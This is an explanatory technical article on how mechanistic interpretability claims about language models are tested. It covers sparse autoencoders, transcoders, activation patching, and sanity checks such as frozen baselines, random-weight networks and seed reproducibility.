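# How mechanistic interpretability findings are validated: single-layer features and cross-layer circuits

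## Two kinds of explanation and what each one claims

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the computations inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. Engineers choose a large language model's architecture and training data, but an automatic procedure sets its billions of weights, and nobody designs the steps by which the finished model answers a question. Researchers can inspect those steps to a degree that is rare in other sciences. They can read every number in the network, rerun an input and get the same result, and overwrite any intermediate value. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this access is still not understanding, because knowing each multiplication does not reveal what procedure the multiplications carry out together.

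Researchers offer two main kinds of explanation. The first lists the features, or meaningful parts, present in the numbers that the network computes at a single layer. The second, a circuit, traces how particular parts connected across layers produce a particular output. Both begin as hypotheses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into decomposing the network, describing what the pieces do, and validating the descriptions, and it criticizes the field for commonly treating hypotheses as conclusions. The two kinds of explanation claim different things, and a suitable test depends on what is being claimed.

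*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studies how a small 18-layer language model at the AI company Anthropic completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which will serve as an example here. The model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%.

### How a transformer processes the prompt

A transformer, the architecture behind these language models, first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a starting vector for each token, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda's *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), layer $l$ does the following to the vector $x$ at token position $t$:

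$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

Both lines add to the vector rather than replacing it, so the vector at each position is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have contributed. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Every layer reads its input from the stream and writes its result back, and whatever a layer has written stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

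An attention head moves information from one token position to another. One part of its weights determines which earlier tokens it draws on, and another determines what it copies from them. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (these are the layer's neurons), multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

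On the Jordan prompt, the prediction comes from the vector at "of". Information specific to Jordan has to reach that position from the tokens of his name, and only attention heads can move it there. Some step also has to combine his first and last names, because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies a basketball player.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so a researcher cannot simply read off a layer's content from its neurons. That would be possible if, for example, one neuron were active on basketball and another on golf, and some neurons in image models are this specific. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads are polysemantic too, and that whole layers are too coarse a unit. The residual stream has no neurons, and its axes have no special status, because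 one could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use the word for a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the space of activations, an activation being the vector that the network computes at one layer for one token. To show that superposition happens, they trained a tiny network to squeeze five features through two dimensions and recover them on the other side:

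$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. When the features were often active, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When features were inactive 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

Packing features this way makes them interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, a readout of its inactive neighbour gives cos 72°, or about 0.31, instead of 0. A negative bias $b$ and the ReLU can filter out an error of that size. But if both neighbours of an inactive feature are active at once, the readout rises to 0.62 and the feature appears to be present. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are rarely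 active together. Spaces with many dimensions have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which revisits the model with equally important features, describes an intermediate regime in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions but still leaves some out entirely.

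Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far their toy results generalise to real networks. They also declined to settle on a definition of a feature. Defining features as whatever humans find understandable would exclude concepts that a network has and people lack, so they provisionally treated a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Nobody can check that definition directly, which is partly why a claim to have found a feature needs so much testing.

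### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a layer's activations are sums of a few directions drawn from a large stock, it should be possible to learn the stock from examples. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small auxiliary network for this purpose. An encoder turns an activation $x$ with $n$ dimensions into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the list. In the form that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give:

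$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x}(f) = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the strengths from going negative and sets most of them to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and all the columns together make up the dictionary. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}(f(x)) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

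The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises using many features at once. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second penalty relative to the first. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), an early SAE paper, uses the sum of the feature strengths as $S$. McDougall and colleagues instead penalise the number of active features, whose average per token is called L0. Another variant, TopK, keeps the $K$ strongest features and zeroes the rest.

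Applied to the residual stream at "Jordan", an SAE might return something like this, with labels and numbers invented for illustration:

$$x \approx 7\,d_{\text{Michael Jordan}} + 3\,d_{\text{end of a full name}} + 2\,d_{\text{subject of a factual sentence}} + \dots$$

The SAE outputs numbered directions and their strengths. A person or another language model writes the labels afterwards, usually from the texts on which each feature is most active. The method also assumes that features are directions and are rarely active, so it cannot find any other kind.

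A transcoder has the same architecture and a different target. Its input is the vector that enters an MLP, and training pushes its output towards the vector that leaves the MLP:

$$\mathcal{L}_{TC}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - TC(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z_{TC}(x) \rVert_1$$

Here $z_{TC}(x)$ is the list of feature strengths. So an SAE decomposes a representation, while a transcoder imitates a computation.

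Dunefsky and colleagues explain what the change buys with an example. Suppose one SAE feature before an MLP is active on Polish surnames, and a researcher finds, on one input, that it helps to activate another feature after the MLP. Would English surnames activate the later feature too? Might the Polish-surname feature sometimes be active without any such effect? One input cannot settle this, because the influence passes through a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and changes from input to input. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct contribution of feature $i$ in one layer to feature $i'$ in a later layer, at the same token, is a product:

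$$z_i(x)\,\left(f_{\text{dec},i} \cdot f_{\text{enc},i'}\right)$$

The factor $z_i(x)$ is the earlier feature's strength on this prompt. The dot product between the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. This makes transcoders convenient for building circuits. But the formula describes the transcoders, and a transcoder can match an MLP's output without computing it the same way.

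In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When several successive MLPs reinforce the same concept, per-layer transcoders may need a separate feature for it at every layer, while a CLT can use one. CLTs are hard to scale because the number of decoder weights grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues at Google released SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters, but released CLTs only for the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion. According to *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), researchers have used CLTs to study how models plan ahead and handle several languages, and how jailbreak prompts get around their safety training.

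### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers build a dictionary of features from observation alone. To find out whether some part of the network matters for an output, they interfere with it. The blunt method is ablation, in which they remove the part's contribution and record what happens to the output. They ablate an attention head by overwriting its output, and a feature by subtracting its direction, scaled by its strength, from the activation. Zero is a common replacement value, though it isn't inherently an "off" setting. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average over a dataset slightly more principled.

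Activation patching replaces the value with one from a run on another input. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the usual procedure as three runs. On the Jordan prompt, they could go as follows, using invented numbers and scoring each run by the logit for "basketball" minus the logit for "football".

- Clean run: the model processes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the researcher saves its activations. The score is 4.
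- Corrupted run: the name becomes Tom Brady, an American football player. The score falls to −2.
- Patched run: the model processes the Brady prompt again, but at one middle layer the researcher overwrites the residual stream at the surname with the saved vector from "Jordan". The score comes out at 2.8.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how language models count letters, uses a standard way to put such results on a common scale. One takes the patched run's gain over the corrupted run and divides it by the whole gap between the corrupted run and the clean one:

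$$\frac{2.8 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = \frac{4.8}{6} = 0.8$$

The patch restored 80% of the difference, so by that layer the vector at the surname contains most of the information that separates the two athletes' sports. The patch does not show which layers put the information there, because the saved vector already includes the contributions of every layer before it. It also cannot detect anything the two prompts share. Both ask for a sport, so components that represent "the answer is a sport" can be essential to the completion and still show no effect. Finding them would require keeping the name and changing the question.

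The direction of patching also matters. Copying clean values into a corrupted run, known as denoising, tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted values into a clean run, known as noising, tests whether the part is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use an AND gate and an OR gate to show that the two tests can give different results. If an output needs both A and B, restoring only one doesn't bring the output back, but breaking either one removes it. If A or B is enough, restoring either one brings the output back, but breaking only one has no effect, so a researcher who relied on noising would conclude that neither matters. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of score and of corrupted prompt can also change the result, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

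### Four claims

"This feature represents Michael Jordan" can mean four different claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The *reconstruction claim* is that the features, added together, rebuild the activation. This alone doesn't show that the features are the model's concepts, because any full set of perpendicular axes, even a random one, rebuilds the residual stream perfectly. The claim is more informative when only a few features are active at a time, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that sparsity is an imperfect stand-in for interpretability.

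The *description claim* is that a feature's label is right. A label can describe what makes the feature active, what the feature does to later layers, or both. One of the features that Ameisen and colleagues grouped under Michael Jordan is more strongly active on the word "synergy". The label is adequate for the basketball prompt but would be wrong as a description of the feature over all text.

A feature can also have an accurate label but no influence on the output, if no later layer uses the information it carries. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, paraphrasing earlier work by Harding, therefore require more than correlation before they call an activation pattern a representation of some property. Removing the information should make the model worse at tasks that depend on it, and inserting it where it does not belong should cause predictable errors. For example, adding a "basketball" feature to the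 Brady prompt should push the answer towards basketball. The *effect claim* is that the feature or component changes the output. This can be true even if the label is wrong. Ablating a feature labelled "Michael Jordan" would still lower the logit for "basketball" if the feature actually represented Chicago sports or American celebrities in general.

The most demanding claim is the *mechanism claim*, that the model goes through the intermediate steps listed in the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness means that the explanation and the model give the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness means that the intermediate values the explanation predicts at each layer also closely match the model's own, over a stated range of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness and a more practical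 criterion, which is whether the explanation and the model respond alike when both are disturbed in the same way.

Ablation can show that two features affect an output without showing how they produce it. Suppose that ablating either a "Michael Jordan" feature or a later "basketball" feature lowers the logit for "basketball". The name feature might activate the basketball feature, which then produces the answer. Or the name feature might promote the answer directly, while the basketball feature only picks up the same signal and amplifies it. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. Distinguishing them requires path patching, which changes only what one component passes to one chosen recipient.

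A single-layer account of the Jordan prompt consists of two claims. The reconstruction claim is that the activation at "Jordan" in this layer is approximately the sum of the listed features, and the description claim is that those features have the stated meanings. An analyst who ablates the features can add the effect claim. The account can't support the mechanism claim, because a list of the features present at one layer doesn't show how they arose or what later layers do with them. Sharkey and colleagues criticize sparse dictionaries in general for the same reason, since they decompose the inputs and outputs of a network's mechanisms but not the mechanisms themselves.

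A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation. Researchers who propose one claim that it is responsible for most of some behaviour, which commits them to the effect claim for its parts and the mechanism claim for its connections. If the parts are learned features, researchers also make the reconstruction claim, and any doubt about the dictionary those features came from applies to the circuit too. Attention heads and MLP layers are already part of the network, so they don't need to be reconstructed, but researchers still have to work out what each one does.

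The circuit that Ameisen and colleagues propose for the Jordan prompt is of this second kind and uses features from a CLT. They derived it from an attribution graph, which maps how the active features contribute to one another and to the output on one prompt. The circuit has two main paths. One starts from "plays" and "sport" and runs through features for saying the name of a sport, which raise the logits for basketball, football and other sports. The other starts from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities and runs through basketball features, which raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the one for "football". On this account, the model narrows the answer to a sport and picks out the particular sport through separate paths whose effects add up at the end, which a list of features at one layer could not have shown.

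They then tested it in the original model. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the logit for "basketball" and a comparatively small effect on the other group, as expected if the paths run in parallel. Suppressing the basketball features in between also had a large effect on the logit. This is good evidence for the effect claim about all three groups, and for the part of the mechanism claim that says neither main path depends much on the other. It is weaker evidence for the individual arrows. The experiments also held attention fixed at the pattern from the undisturbed run, so the circuit covers what the attention heads carry to "of" but doesn't explain why they attend to "Jordan".

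## Testing whether a feature dictionary finds real structure in a layer

An SAE returns a list of features for the activation at "Jordan" whether or not the layer contains anything like them. Before interpreting the features, an investigator therefore needs some evidence that they depend on the layer and not on accidents of the SAE's training. The check that takes the least effort is measuring how well the features reconstruct the activation, but it is also the check that an SAE with the wrong features can most easily pass.

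### Reconstruction scores

Explained variance compares the SAE's squared error with the error of always guessing the layer's average activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2\right]}$$

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average activation. It means little without L0, the average number of features active at once, because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations more accurately by using more features.

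Explained variance weights each part of the activation by its size, but a small part can strongly affect the model's next-token prediction. Researchers therefore also replace the layer's activations with the reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the next-token loss rises. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) divides this rise by the rise from replacing the activations with zeros. For example, if the loss were 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 8.0 with zeros, the ratio would be 0.2/5.0, or 4%. Papers often report the complement, here 96%, as the loss recovered.

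A dictionary can do well on all of these with the wrong directions. Take a layer with two dimensions and four true features, which point east, west, north and south. On every token, one horizontal and one vertical feature are active, at strengths that vary. A token with east at strength 3 and north at strength 1 has the activation (3, 1). Now suppose that the SAE has learned the four diagonal directions instead. Northeast is (1, 1)/√2 and southeast is (1, −1)/√2, and together they give

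$$(3, 1) = 2.83\,d_{\text{NE}} + 1.41\,d_{\text{SE}}$$

The same works for every other token, so the diagonal dictionary explains 100% of the variance with at most two features active at once and leaves the model's loss unchanged. Yet each of its directions is 45 degrees from the nearest true one. Penalising the sum of the feature strengths doesn't reliably favour the true features. It does on (3, 1), where their strengths sum to 4 and the diagonal ones to 4.24. But on (2, 2) the true strengths still sum to 4, while the diagonal dictionary uses only northeast, at a strength of 2.83, so the penalty favours the diagonal dictionary.

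Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a few dozen active features can't reconstruct every point exactly, but the SAE has many features to choose from. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to an arbitrary vector typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, which accounts for about 12% of the vector's squared length. Twenty directions, each chosen to fit what the earlier ones left over, together account for most of the vector.

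### Synthetic data with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from features of their own choosing. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in 100 dimensions and built each activation as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 features were active at a time. In one version, all features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about 1 activation in 16 to 1 in 300,000, to imitate the long tail of rare features that SAEs find in real models. The SAEs were given favorable settings, with room for exactly 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20.

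The experiment covered four types of SAE. TopK keeps a fixed number of features active for each token, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number across a batch of tokens. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own. The researchers then found the learned direction closest to each true feature.

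When the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. BatchTopK learned a direction with a cosine above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 true features. TopK recovered 99.9%. When the frequencies were unequal, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The training loss encourages this because a feature that is active once in 300,000 tokens adds almost nothing to the average error.

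Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on active features. A dictionary of wrong directions might need 15 features for one activation and 30 for another. BatchTopK allows this because it limits only the average over a batch, whereas TopK uses exactly 20 features for every activation and so penalises wrong directions more. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. TopK's advantage disappeared on real activations, and they concluded that it was an artefact of the simplified data. However, TopK again did better on *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a more structured benchmark whose features co-occur and form hierarchies. With 20 active features, the average true feature there had a cosine of 0.64 with its closest TopK direction and 0.32 with its closest BatchTopK direction.

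The 7 to 9% figure is not a reliable estimate for language models, because features in the 100-dimensional test are probably much harder to tell apart than those in a language model. In that test, a feature's nearest neighbour has a cosine of about 0.36 with it. The average is about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench, which puts 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would be about as crowded as SynthSAEBench's. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs of five types on SynthSAEBench, and their directions had average cosines of 0.56 to 0.79 with the true features paired with them. These averages leave out true features without a partner, which raises them relative to the 0.32 and 0.64 above.

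Even in this easier setting, SAEs that reconstruct the data better don't always recover the true features better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick features one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left over, reconstructed the data well by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves.

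SAE training brings the decoder closer to the true features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested this on synthetic data by using a trained TopK SAE's decoder as the starting point for a slower, conventional dictionary learning method. The trained decoder started with an average cosine similarity of 0.87 to the true features and reached 0.94 within 5 rounds. A random decoder started at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach 0.94. The advantage was smaller for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs.

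All these tests assume that activations are sparse sums of directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that an SAE that fails on synthetic data designed to suit it is unlikely to work on a real model. An SAE that passes might still fail on a real model.

### Frozen baselines on real activations

Real activations come without an answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with handicapped ones. If the usual scores measure how good the learned features are, they reasoned, an SAE that can't learn its features properly should do much worse. They handicapped SAEs in three ways:

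- Frozen decoder: the feature directions stay at random values, and the encoder learns when to use each one.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction may move, but its cosine with its random starting point has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine what activates each feature stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

They trained all of these and ordinary SAEs, each with 73,728 features, on 500 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The results below are averages over three seeds for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160.

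| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing score is the accuracy with which a single feature picks out a known concept, such as the language of a text. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score comes from RAVEL, which tests whether one fact about an entity can be changed without disturbing others. Another measure is how well a written description predicts where a feature is active. The trained SAE scored 0.90 on this measure and the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

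Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs holds only if one takes the best baseline on each measure. The soft-frozen SAE comes closest on explained variance and editing but is 0.06 behind on probing. The frozen decoder does better on probing but is far behind on the other two. Across three combinations of model and layer, the trained SAEs were significantly ahead in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on editing.

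Some of the gaps are within measurement noise. Chanin evaluated one unchanged SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated that two single scores must differ by 0.035 on one-feature probing, or 0.016 on description scores, for the difference to be meaningful. The trained SAE's lead over the frozen decoder on probing is 0.029, which is below the probing threshold.

A near-tie could mean that the trained SAEs have learned little or that the scores don't measure what they have learned, and there is good evidence for the second possibility. On Llama 3 8B, one JumpReLU baseline with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet its RAVEL editing score was 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. RAVEL averages how often the intended fact changes with how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. Chanin found a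 worse fault in another common benchmark, which scores how well deleting a few features removes a spurious association from a classifier. On synthetic data, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Probing scores did rise with true recovery, but on one version of the task nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, too close to the maximum to distinguish good dictionaries from mediocre ones.

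The baselines are also less random than they sound. In each of them, a large part of the SAE trains normally. The frozen decoder in the table used random directions with the same covariance as real activations, so they already lean towards the directions in which activations vary most. The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom still. At the limit, one can write each of its directions as

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u$$

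where $d_0$ is the starting direction and $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to it, which training is free to choose. In a space of 2,304 dimensions nearly everything is almost perpendicular to $d_0$, so $d$ can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with practically any true feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within the permitted range of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a close match but not a partial one, and a partial match with a well-trained encoder may be all that probing and description scores need, since both depend on when a feature is active.

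The paper's variations support this reading. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which shrinks the free part from 0.6 to 0.31, lowered explained variance from 0.785 to 0.691 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. With the directions fully frozen, the same kind of random start gave 0.430 and 0.562. Letting the directions move evidently improves both scores, and the soft-frozen decoder lets them move a good deal.

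None of this shows that the SAEs learned real features. After only 5% of its training, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, against a final 0.86, while most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that much of SAE training is lazy in this sense, meaning that it lowers the loss through small adjustments and discovers few new directions. They describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs. That seems right, because an insensitive test can't show that real features are absent. The synthetic experiments are better evidence against the SAEs themselves. The researchers didn't run the baselines on transcoders, so it is unknown how the dictionaries used to build attribution graphs would compare.

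### Networks with random weights

Freezing part of an SAE tests whether the SAE's training matters. To test whether the language model's training matters, Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For some versions they drew new weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, and for others they used the models' weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no token had a consistent vector.

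In the larger models, feature descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, while the control scored near chance. Explained variance was often similar too. Splicing in the reconstruction doesn't help tell the two apart, because a random network predicts badly with or without it.

One possible reason is that text is already sparse, since any particular word is rare. Suppose that the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, where $D$ holds the directions and $z$ their strengths. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

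$$Wx = (WD)z$$

This is again a sparse sum, with the same strengths and new directions. A random network can therefore preserve structure from the text, and toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that its nonlinear layers may sharpen it. An SAE trained on such a network finds real structure that the network did not learn.

One simple measure did separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks it stayed low, and most features responded to only one or a few tokens.

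A reply in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the result, explains the tied scores in the same way. Features for a single token are the easiest to describe, because "active on this word" predicts their activity almost perfectly. The discussion also mentions that Anthropic's first SAE paper, in 2023, included a one-layer model with random weights. Many of that model's features were for single tokens, and Anthropic's researchers could not make much sense of the rest. One commenter blames the evaluation methods and bets that features from random networks are much worse than those from real language models. Heap and colleagues don't claim otherwise, but their experiment undermines the average description score as evidence of learned features. The experiment gives investigators a useful control, because features that an SAE also finds in a randomised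 copy of the model can be explained without reference to what the model learned.

### Retraining from another seed

If an SAE's features reflect real structure in the layer, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm that pairs each feature with exactly one feature in the other SAE and maximizes the total cosine similarity across pairs. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

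On an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, SAEs with about 32,000 features each shared 42% of their features when trained from different random seeds. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, they shared 30%. Across nine seeds on the smaller model, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK ones.

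Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, with a description score of 0.87. The feature matched to it in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of about 0.10, responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A single SAE therefore probably misses many features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a definitive list of the model's features.

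However, 30 to 42% is high compared with chance, because random directions in spaces this large almost never have a cosine of 0.7. Lazy training can't easily explain it either. If two vectors start out perpendicular and each turns towards the same new direction as far as the soft-frozen limit allows, their final cosine is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The shared features must have moved much further than that from their starting points. But a cosine of 0.7 is a lenient standard for calling two features the same, since the diagonal directions in the two-dimensional example have a cosine of 0.71 with the true ones and would pass.

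SAEs can also learn similar features because they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, Google's earlier collection of SAEs, that every SAE in it was initialized with the same random seed. They suspect this is why other researchers found Gemma Scope's features so similar from one layer to the next.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the first group was larger. The average feature recurred in about 75% of runs. This is well above the figures of Paulo and Belrose, perhaps partly because Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and matched features only by decoder direction.

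Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The four-to-one ratio roughly compensates for unstable features being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details of the text. Their descriptions mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features.

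Yet Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features weren't just noise, because together they occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. The SAEs differ in how they divide that region into directions, much as the compass and diagonal directions divide the same plane. An investigator could therefore trust that the region exists without trusting any one unstable feature in it. The researchers also pooled the features from several runs and built new SAEs from those that recurred most often. After brief tuning, these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones.

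More training data makes features more reproducible even after it has nearly stopped improving reconstruction. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was close to the reference even at 5 million tokens. But the share of features that matched the reference, by the rule of Paulo and Belrose, was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, the share rose from 28% to 47%. These figures may be too high, because the runs may have started from the same weights. Two of the three example pairs listed in the paper have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely otherwise.

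Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features, provided the amounts are large enough. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that only one set of features is best. The compass example shows how the second assumption can fail, in which case no amount of data would determine which directions are right.

These comparisons match features by direction, and two features that point the same way can still be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features have the same effect. Li worked with two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings. The test was to ablate a feature from one SAE and, separately, its match from another. If $\delta$ is the change in the model's output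 after the first ablation and $\delta'$ the change after the matched one, the error over a set of images is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

Li counted an ablation as carrying over if the error was at most 0.25. This happened for 12% of matched pairs at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. Every successful pair had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs that met this standard failed anyway. The same error, measured at the ablated layer itself, shows how that can happen. It equals

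$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the two decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' strengths across the image tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Two features with identical directions and equal overall strength, but with $\rho$ at 0.8, have an error of 0.4 and fail.

No ablation carried over into SAEs with frozen random decoders, but this is a weak control because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any trained one and so fails almost by construction. SAEs trained on random noise with the same covariance as the real activations are a stronger control. On SigLIP, they left 10.6% of the variance in their noise unexplained, slightly more than the 9.6% that ordinary SAEs left in real activations. However, they needed 819 active features per token, compared with 223 for the ordinary SAEs. None of the 2,560 SigLIP ablations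 carried over into the noise-trained SAEs, and only one did in the half-size DINOv2 setting.

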